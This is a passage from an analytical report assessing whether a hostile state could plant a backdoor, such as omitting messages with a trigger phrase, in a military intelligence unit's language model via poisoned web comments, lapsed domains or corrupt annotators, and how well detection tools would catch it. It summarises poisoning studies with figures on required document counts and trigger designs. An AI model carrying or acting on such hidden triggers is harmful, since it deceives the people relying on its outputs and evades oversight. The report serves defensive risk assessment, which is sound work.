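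Neither law covers the systems that matter most to the unit. As Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), AB 2013 also applies to companies that fine-tune someone else's model. But according to Popular AI, it exempts defence systems that only a federal body can use. A contractor that fine-tunes a commercial model only for a federal intelligence unit therefore does not have to document the data, though it would if it fine-tuned the same model for Californian estate agents. The AI Act also excludes systems with exclusively military purposes.

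More detailed summaries might not help as much as their supporters expect. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that outsiders don't know how the companies' crawlers find pages or decide which to copy first. Earlier research found that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A military unit that works in a language few people write online may therefore be relying on a model that learned that language from a small, unrepresentative selection of pages.

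Orr also argues that developers assemble datasets by trial and error and later give a neater account of how they did it. If that is right, the developer's private records may also have gaps, so the reviewer shouldn't assume that a complete list exists.

### A corpus that anyone can search

OLMo 3 is the best available test of what full disclosure would achieve. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, released this family of language models in November 2025 along with the weights, the training code and the data from every stage. The pretraining corpus contains about 9 trillion tokens, and the developers used roughly 6 trillion of them. Wan and colleagues exclude nonprofit developers from their index, so OLMo 3 has no score.

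| Question | GPT-6 Astra | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which files? | Broad categories and one named dataset | The whole corpus, free to download |
| Where and when collected? | A crawler's name, a period of 13 years and kinds of website | Recorded addresses for web pages |
| Who wrote the content? | Not disclosed | Unknown for most web pages |
| Is it trustworthy? | The developer reports filtering for quality and safety | Anyone can inspect and rerun the filters |

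The institute also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. If an OLMo model called a warship a fishing boat, a reviewer could search the corpus for "grey heron at low tide" and see which pages contained it. A match would show that the phrase was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer.

The reviewer would have to know which phrase to search for. Reading OLMo 3's 6 trillion training tokens at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take one person more than 30,000 years. Automated searches can look for known tricks and strange repetitions, but a well-written false page about a naval pier contains neither. Most of OLMo 3's text also comes from Common Crawl, so the same page, by the same unknown commenters, could be in both models' training data.

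OLMo 3 therefore shows that the first AI Now premise, that nobody can trace the text and labour behind commercial models, combines two claims, one about files and addresses and one about authors. Files and addresses are hard to trace mainly because companies don't publish what they know. The premise is right about authors, who can't be traced even when the corpus is published. Openness also lets an adversary study the published filters and write pages that pass them. It still gives a reviewer much more to work with, which is one reason open corpora might interest a state that wants to train its own model.

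### Licensed, bought and synthetic data

Some training data is licensed rather than crawled from the web, and it ought to be easier to trace. When a developer licenses a newspaper's archive, the contract identifies the seller, and the newspaper has bylines, editors and a record of corrections, so authorship is far easier to establish than for a web page. The press has reported many such deals, but according to Wan and colleagues, only IBM discloses its licensed sources. In the EU form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose "other" rather than yes or no when asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

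Purchases from data brokers, which compile and sell records about people, are harder to follow. On the EU form, developers state whether they used private datasets from third parties such as database providers and data intermediaries. OpenAI answered yes, named none, and wrote that the data span "a diverse set of domains and contexts". These third parties could include brokers, but the answer doesn't confirm it. Even the developer may know only the last seller, because brokers also buy from one another.

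To trace synthetic data, a reviewer also has to find out what the AI models that generated it were trained on. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that produced training data for GPT-6 Astra. For one of these, the reviewer can consult OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), which covers that model's own data. But OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models that it doesn't name, so the reviewer can't trace what those were trained on.

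OLMo 3 has the same weakness, because its developers generated some of the answers for its post-training with Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's disclosures about training data are among the sparse ones in the index. A defence ministry that would never buy a Chinese model could choose OLMo 3 for its openness and get a model trained partly on the output of one. The developers published those answers, but nobody outside Alibaba can examine Qwen's training data.

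### The people who write and score answers

Besides giving bad scores, a hostile worker could try to train a model to slant its answers whenever a chosen name or topic comes up. Khlaaf and colleagues also list this attack, known as model-spinning.

In one respect, though, paid workers should be easier to trace than people who write web pages. The company that hires them has contracts and payment records, and its software can record who scored which answer and when. The company can also give the same pair of answers to several workers and look into anyone who keeps disagreeing with the rest. These checks provide direct evidence about whether the work is trustworthy, which hardly exists for web text. The records are less reliable where firms subcontract or workers share accounts.

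Developers publish very little about where their training data came from. The index has 12 indicators for data acquisition, including ones for the instructions given to workers and for their pay, location and legal protections. OpenAI satisfied one of the 12 and xAI none. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions vendors and "experienced professionals" who created examples of office work, but doesn't name the vendors or the countries.

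The reviewer has good reason to press hardest on this point, because each worker can have a large influence on a model. OpenAI used about 40 contractors in 2022 to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. On average, each would have supplied 2.5 per cent of the human judgements, whereas any single web page makes up a tiny share of the pretraining data. Developers of current models probably use many more people, as well as AI graders, but a handful of specialists may still write most of the examples on a narrow subject such as military Arabic.

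Public documents do not identify the data used to train the intelligence unit's model, and even a complete private record would not identify most of the people who wrote it. The reviewer should still ask for that record, especially the part covering paid labour, because it would make an investigation possible if something went wrong. The gaps in the record mean that an attack through the training data is possible, but not that one is likely to work.

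## Estimating whether an outsider could plant a backdoor

Suppose an adversary wants the intelligence unit's model to leave out every message that contains a certain phrase. The adversary's text has to reach the developer's corpus and get past the filters. The model then has to learn the behaviour from that text and keep it through post-training. Finally, someone has to use the phrase in a message that the unit intercepts, which would be easy because the adversary writes many of those messages.

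Researchers have tested the harder steps one or two at a time, on models much smaller than the ones the Pentagon uses. Their results partly support AI Now's second premise, that an adversary can use untraced data to plant behaviour. But the main figures come from different experiments and are harder to combine than they seem.

### Altering a web dataset

The claim Khlaaf and colleagues quote, that researchers could guarantee malicious examples would appear in training data, comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The study examined only whether someone could alter a dataset, not what a model would learn from it. Most of its evidence came from ten datasets that were lists of web addresses for images, usually with captions. Because the lists did not change after publication, they kept pointing to domains whose owners had stopped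 paying for them. Anyone could buy such a domain and serve different images to everyone who downloaded the dataset later.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 worth of lapsed domains would have given a buyer control of about 40,000 of the 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or 0.01 per cent. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of each of the ten datasets they examined. They also found that malicious edits could end up in the copies of Wikipedia that developers download. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before anyone removed it.

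These particular weaknesses are mostly gone. Six of the ten datasets have adopted integrity checks, which compare the hash of each downloaded file with the hash of the original. The lapsed-domain method depended on datasets that stored only addresses. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who bought the harbour worker's domain today could not change last year's copy, though they could put what they liked into the next one. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

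### How many documents a simple backdoor needs

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text. If an attacker did need a fixed percentage, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train large models on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 72 models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

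The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets for the largest models contained 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

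The backdoor was very simple, meant only to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

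One plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on billions of extra clean tokens does little to change what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution.

The researchers got a similar result with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. When they then imitated post-training by teaching the model to answer in English even when the question was in German, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The study's main limit, which they acknowledge, is that it doesn't show an attack that lasts through realistic post-training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a pretrained model, before the developer has turned it into a product.

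### From a comment box to a corpus

Souly and colleagues put their poison straight into the training set. An outsider can't do that, but can post comments under other people's web pages, as visitors do on the harbour worker's site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

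P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

For the first, they looked at about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced comments in saved copies of the pages with their own text, so they never had to post on a real site. The software that converts web pages into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Finally, they ran the pages through the filters that the Allen Institute built for OLMo 3. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let 28.8 per cent through. A check for English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of the rest, so 5.5 per cent passed all three filters.

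At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages taken at random from the crawl to get 250 documents into the corpus. About 97 in 100 of those pages have no comments. An attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which spam software could do easily.

The estimate probably overstates the attacker's access to comment sections, because fewer than a quarter of the pages that have them let people post without an account, and some sites have defences against bots that the researchers could not see in a saved page. It also comes from a single set of filters designed for English, so it can't be applied directly to the language the unit intercepts. Graf and colleagues think an attacker might saturate a less widely written language more easily, because there is less other text in it.

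Combining the 0.13 per cent with the 250 documents is riskier still. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, including several hundred tokens of gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with one short comment each would have the same effect. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 1.2 per cent of the gibberish poison survived, compared with about 65 per cent of false claims written in normal English. An attacker would therefore have a better chance of getting past such a pipeline with normal English, but the 250-document result comes from deliberately meaningless text.

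Other ways to plant text on strangers' pages may not work at all. The same researchers found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because browsers load advertisements separately from the page that the crawler saves. Using an AI model to revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival.

### A backdoor that acts and survives post-training

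In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through the whole process of building an agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poisoned in the main experiments. They then post-trained each model in three clean stages: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on computer tasks that software could score. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker when the trigger appeared.

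The researchers wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant misbehaved, while others stated the rule in plain prose, like a technical note. They also tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a type of file path already found on the target's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to plant it.

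Plain prose combined with the file path worked best by a wide margin. After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The success rate for a single attempt was 50.9 per cent. The first figure is more relevant to an agent that encounters the trigger all day, since the attacker gets many chances, and the second to an analyst who asks for one summary each evening.

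With the rare string, the same model's rates were 10.5 per cent over 32 attempts and 1.8 per cent for a single attempt. Poison written as imitated conversations was much less effective, reaching 3.2 per cent over 32 attempts even with the file path. Without a trigger, the plain-prose models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples after post-training, and the poisoned models' benchmark scores were normal.

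The attack's weak point is the amount of poisoned text it needs. In these experiments, 0.01 per cent of the text was 50,000 documents, so 0.1 per cent was about 500,000. To get that many into a corpus through comments, an attacker would have to try about 370 million times.

| Poisoned documents | Attempted placements at 0.13% | Comments posted, if the attacker skips pages without them | Results in experiments |
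|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 | Gibberish backdoor worked before post-training; command backdoor failed in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 1.9 million | 63,000 | Command backdoor at 4 billion parameters: 1.4% over 32 attempts (rare string, one run) |
| 50,000 | 37 million | 1.3 million | Command backdoor at 4 billion parameters: 0.8% over 32 attempts (rare string, one run) |
| 500,000 | 370 million | 13 million | Command backdoor at 4 billion parameters: 92.7% with the file path, 10.5% with the rare string (averages of three runs) |

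The figures in the last column, from 1.4 to 92.7 per cent, don't form a smooth curve because the runs didn't all use the same trigger. At 4 billion parameters, the runs with 2,500 and 50,000 documents used only the rare string, which is the weaker trigger, and the researchers could afford only one run of each. The comparable run with the full amount of poison reached 20.0 per cent. The run with 2,500 documents did slightly better than the one with 50,000, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably noise. They tested the file path with 2,500 documents only on the two smaller models, and it did not work on either after post-training.

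### Why larger models kept one effect and lost another

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text, but their result seems to contradict the one above. Their poison consisted of claims that one of two rival companies was better, and their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1 per cent poison, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the difference shrank to less than 3 percentage points. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

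Larger models thus lost more of what the attacker had taught them, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiments, the success rate over 32 attempts with the file path rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion.

The most likely explanation is that post-training removes behaviour that it contradicts and leaves the rest alone. A preference for one company affects answers to ordinary questions, which are what instruction training teaches a model to give. Larger models learn this better, so they keep less of the bias. The command backdoor affects behaviour only when a particular kind of file path appears, and nothing in the clean post-training data deals with that. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such a rare association through later training.

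This explanation also fits the earlier results. Training a model to answer German questions in English directly opposes a backdoor that switches to German, and it removed the backdoor almost completely. But nobody has tested the explanation by planting both kinds of behaviour in the same models. The two studies also used different measures, since one measured small shifts in preference and the other counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. Their post-training differed too, and their model sizes barely overlap.

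If the explanation is right, it is bad news for the intelligence unit, because the planted behaviour would resemble the command backdoor more than the brand preference. Post-training teaches a model to write good summaries, but it is unlikely to include examples in which the adversary's phrase appears and the model has to keep the message.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The difficulty of planting a backdoor in a current commercial model depends heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training text. Suppose a model's corpus holds 10 trillion tokens. The poisoned documents used by Hu and colleagues averaged about 200 tokens, so 500,000 of them would make up only 0.001 per cent of the corpus. A state could plausibly produce that many. If the attacker instead needs 0.1 per cent, it would have to place around 50 million documents. Doing so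 through comments would take some 37 billion attempts, compared with the two or three billion pages usually in a single release of Common Crawl.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data, but they found this for backdoors that produce gibberish or switch languages. Two runs by Hu and colleagues hint that it may not hold for a harder behaviour. Both used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 per cent over 32 attempts, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached 0.8 per cent, although larger models had otherwise been easier to poison. The second model was trained on two and a half times as much clean text, which may explain its lower result. Luck may also explain much of the gap, since otherwise identical runs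 at a 0.1 per cent poisoning rate ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success was still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters, but they could not afford to test larger models. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on planted behaviour is unknown.

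Another gap in the evidence is that the model only had to memorise a fixed command and produce it at the right moment. To drop a message from a summary, the model would have to detect the phrase in one intercept out of thousands, identify which message it belongs to, and write a fluent summary that omits that message. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that an attacker can plant adaptive behaviour as durably as a fixed command.

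A large campaign might give itself away by making the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this general damage and did not measure backdoors. They define it as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the share of poison, and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. If the training objective changed smoothly with the amount of poison, a would normally equal 2, because a fully trained model is at a minimum of the error, where a small change in its parameters raises the error in proportion to the square of the change. In experiments with small language models, the fitted values of a were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

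They explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A training method that ignores these examples loses that information, while one that uses them lets in more poison. The exponent depends on how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme, measured by a number q, and on how plentiful the data is. It is q/(q+2) when the amount of data grows in step with the size of the problem, and 2 − 2/q when data is abundant. For q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage about fivefold in the first case and about thirtyfold in the second.

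The theory helps explain why a developer can't assume that a little poison barely harms quality, but it gives the reviewer no way to detect a backdoor. Halder and colleagues deliberately used more poison than an attacker would.

### Poison from the people who write and score answers

An adversary with someone on a contractor's staff needs far fewer examples, few enough that one worker could write them in a few days. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether they mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

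Later stages of training can remove such a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested this on four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach refusal, about 90 in total, made the backdoor work more than 90 per cent of the time. Training on people's preferences, with no poisoned data, then brought that rate close to zero. This is again consistent with post-training removing what it contradicts, since the preference training rewarded refusals.

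The protection disappeared when the researchers poisoned the preference data as well. In one set-up, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples and no more than 1 per cent of the preference data raised the success rate to nearly 100 per cent. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that anyone who checks each stage separately will underestimate the danger. It therefore matters to the intelligence unit whether one contractor supplied both the example answers and the scores. It also means the most efficient attacker may be someone the developer pays, who is only partly an outsider.

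### Propaganda written for models

At least one state-linked network appears to be trying to influence AI models through the web. In February 2024, a French government agency exposed what is now usually called the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that investigators later counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. They concluded that it apparently aimed mainly to flood training data, since it made little effort to attract human readers.

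That is about seven times the 500,000 documents in the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, so a state can produce enough text. It would also own the pages, so it wouldn't have to depend on comment sections. But a network this large is easy to notice, and a developer can block its domains. The TildeOpen developers did so, and also filtered other Russian-language text by topic. A quieter campaign on apparently unrelated websites would be harder to block.

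Evidence that the network has changed chatbots' answers is disputed. *TildeOpen LLM* cites a 2025 audit by the ratings company NewsGuard, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLM Grooming or Data Voids?*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) questioned four chatbots and found that about 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. Most of these references came up on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore attributed these references to gaps in the available information and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

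The two audits used different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims that the network was already spreading, and some of its prompts were leading. Neither audit can show that the propaganda worked through training, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and may repeat a claim they just found there. Hershkovitz mentions both routes. A model on the unit's secret network can't search the public web, so only the training route matters for it, and the audits provide very little evidence about that route.

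The Pravda network's false claims are also not backdoors, since its operators want chatbots to repeat them to everyone. Nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoor planted in a military model. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four main cases, but none is military. They are the Pravda network, the work on Wikipedia and image datasets, a study on the dosing of a blood thinner, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted by talking to it in 2016.

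Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for a real example of the complete attack on AI agents, in which someone plants dormant behaviour, a trigger later activates it, and it causes destruction on many systems at once. In evidence up to 5 August 2026, he found experiments and incidents that matched individual steps, but none that covered the whole sequence. He also warns against treating success rates from separate experiments as if they belonged to one attack, and this warning applies to multiplying the 250 documents by the comment estimate.

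The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring. A successful backdoor would be secret by design, and a government that found one in a military system might not announce it. States also have a legal incentive to poison data early. Samuel White, in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), argues that data poisoning mostly takes place before a conflict, when the law of armed conflict doesn't yet apply. White describes this legal gap without citing an actual operation, but mentions that a US officer has written about the domestic legal authority for American data poisoning, a sign that military lawyers, at least, take the tactic seriously.

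### The risk for the intelligence unit

A hostile state could very probably get some of its text into the training data of the unit's model through comments, its own websites or lapsed domains, and it would have had years to do so. It would also have two advantages that most attackers lack. It could put the trigger phrase in its own messages and wait for the unit to intercept them. And because the developer sells much the same model to the public, it could first test the phrase on the public version to find out whether the attack worked.

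The text is much less likely to teach the model to leave out messages. The closest experiment needed about 500,000 documents to make a 4-billion-parameter model issue one fixed command reliably, and with 2,500 the behaviour almost disappeared. Omitting a message is harder to learn, the unit's model is far larger, and nobody knows whether its size would help the attacker or its much larger corpus would dilute the poisoned text. The evidence doesn't support a numerical probability. The reviewer should record the attack as possible for a well-funded state but undemonstrated on any model of this kind, and should give a corrupt contractor higher priority for investigation than a planted web page.

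## Testing a delivered model for hidden behaviour

Hu and colleagues also found that ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoors in their models to a buyer. On multiple-choice benchmarks of everyday reasoning and school science, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent after pretraining and the clean one 58.3 per cent. After post-training, the models poisoned with plain prose got the first token of a computer command right in 67.2 per cent of tests, against 64.6 per cent for the clean model. They got the whole command right in 11.5 per cent, against 11.9 per cent. A buyer who chose the higher score would have picked a poisoned model on two of these three measures.

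The benchmarks did not detect the hidden behaviour because none of their questions contained the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) report a partial exception. Backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by up to 10 per cent, while the average over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 per cent of normal. But the researchers could see the shift only because they had trained a matching clean model for each poisoned one, and someone who buys a commercial model has no clean version to compare it with.

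Researchers have therefore developed more specialised tests, which search for the trigger, examine the model's internal activity, compare the model with a clean one, or audit the training data.

### Searching for the trigger

The simplest way to search for a backdoor is to try possible triggers one by one. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to plant backdoors in them, producing about 800 versions. They assumed that the tester had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. They listed the real trigger among about 24,000 random tokens, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

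That result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers put the answer on the list. A tester could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases like "grey heron at low tide". More sophisticated searches, which adjust a string step by step to bring out the bad behaviour, never recovered the planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. False alarms were also a problem. In one 4-billion-parameter model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless.

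The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) avoids most of the guessing. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, and the right prompts can make them reproduce fragments of those examples, often including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings, and scores each one by whether the model's attention concentrates on it and whether the output becomes unusually predictable.

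According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models. Microsoft advises against treating the scanner as a complete defence.

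The scanner also works only when the hidden behaviour has a trigger string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test on 18 models whose planted behaviour appeared whenever a user asked for a particular task, whatever the wording. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each model contained fragments of the biased content. For the intelligence unit, the equivalent would be a model that plays down one militia in every summary.

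Another approach is to look for the output an attacker trained the model to produce. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a tool named BAIT that won both of the programme's language-model rounds. BAIT tries each token as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with suspicious certainty, as it might if someone had trained it to produce one fixed sentence. BAIT would be of little use to the unit, because a model that leaves out a message produces no such sentence.

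Most of these tools require the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that needs only the ability to send prompts. It feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next prompt. On the model where this worked best, it found triggers in 10 of 142 runs. Sending that model the same prompt repeatedly found none.

*AuditBench* (2026) is more encouraging for a buyer without the weights. AI agents investigated 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and did best with tools that used a second model to generate varied prompts for the model being tested. However, this approach is better suited to finding a tendency that shows up in many conversations than one that depends on a single phrase, because the investigator has no odd answer to follow up until a prompt happens to include that phrase.

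### Examining internal activations

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but each input produces new activations, the intermediate numbers the network calculates. A backdoor often leaves a clear pattern in these activations. Researchers usually measure a detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

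In the TrojAI programme, simple classifiers trained on activations reached an average AUROC of 0.935 (median 0.993) across the backdoors in 40 language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of prompts containing a trigger from ordinary prompts in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. But in both studies the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to make their examples.

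Some detectors learn what normal activations look like, so they don't need to know the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several of them, and all scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, two older detectors did little better than guessing, while the study's own method was almost perfect.

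Even a perfect detector of this kind cannot detect anything until the trigger appears in an input, so it is more useful for monitoring a running system than for testing a model before purchase.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

If the tester has a trusted version of the same model, comparing the two sets of weights may reveal the trigger without anyone running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned suspect and calculated how strongly the difference affected each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning always affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compared each score with those from about five harmless fine-tuned versions. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

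These models had fewer than a billion parameters, and earlier work suggests that such methods work less well on larger models. Khilar cites detectors whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues also found that analysing weights became much less effective on large models.

The choice of reference model is an even bigger problem for the unit. Khilar's method looks for what fine-tuning added. If an adversary planted the backdoor through web text, it would already be in the pretrained model, and subtracting that model's weights from those of the military version would cancel out the evidence.

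*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) partly avoids this problem because its reference can be a public model from a different family. The researchers train the reference to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on inputs that trigger behaviour those prompts never elicited. They also disagree on prompts close to the trigger in meaning, so a tester may find signs of the hidden behaviour without guessing the trigger's exact words.

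The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups came first. Most of the suspect models had about 7 billion parameters. For a backdoor triggered by gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the better of two measures scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For one triggered by a fixed string, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The method gives an investigator a list of subjects to look into, but it doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor. It also depends on the test prompts including something close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately added a few groups of such prompts. A tester who had never thought of birds or tides might not include any prompts close to the heron phrase.

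### Auditing the training data

The fourth approach looks for poison in the data before training, so it works only for someone who has the data. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports one of the best results. On 19 poisoned training sets that combined different kinds of data, such as images with text, its filter caught an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples and wrongly removed 5.4 per cent of the clean ones.

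Such a filter would be hard to use on a web corpus because poisoned documents could be very rare. In the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, poisoning roughly two documents in every million produced gibberish. At that rate, a filter with TraceGuard's error rates would probably flag both poisoned documents in a million, along with about 54,000 clean ones. A developer could accept losing all the flagged documents, but people could not read them all to find out whether an attack had taken place.

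A filter that removes almost all poisoned training data may still let through enough for an attack to work. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI, estimates that if a filter caught 99.9 per cent of the poison, an attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the corpus. This assumes that the small number of documents used in the gibberish experiment would also be enough for a full-sized model, and the estimate may be far too low for a behaviour that is harder to implant.

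The filters that developers normally use barely separate poisoned text from clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned training text through standard filters. The share that passed was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share for matching clean text. One widely used quality classifier passed 42.6 per cent of the text from Poison Fountain, a project that publishes corrupted material for AI crawlers to collect, but only 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the raw crawl.

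| Method | What the tester needs | Models tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 poisoned models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Trying tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights and a known bad behaviour | 1 to 70 billion | Trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | Up to 97% of random tokens on one model |
| Feeding answers back (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*) | Only the ability to send prompts | Six open models | 10 of 142 runs on the best model | 2 of 1,185 runs on clean models |
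| Comparing weights (Khilar) | Weights, trusted base model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | Under 1 billion | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Comparing activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean public model | Mostly about 7 billion | Relevant prompts ranked well above chance | Not applicable, as it gives no verdict |
| Filtering data (*TraceGuard*) | The training data | 19 poisoned datasets | 98.4% of poisoned examples | 5.4% of clean examples |

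### How well the results carry over

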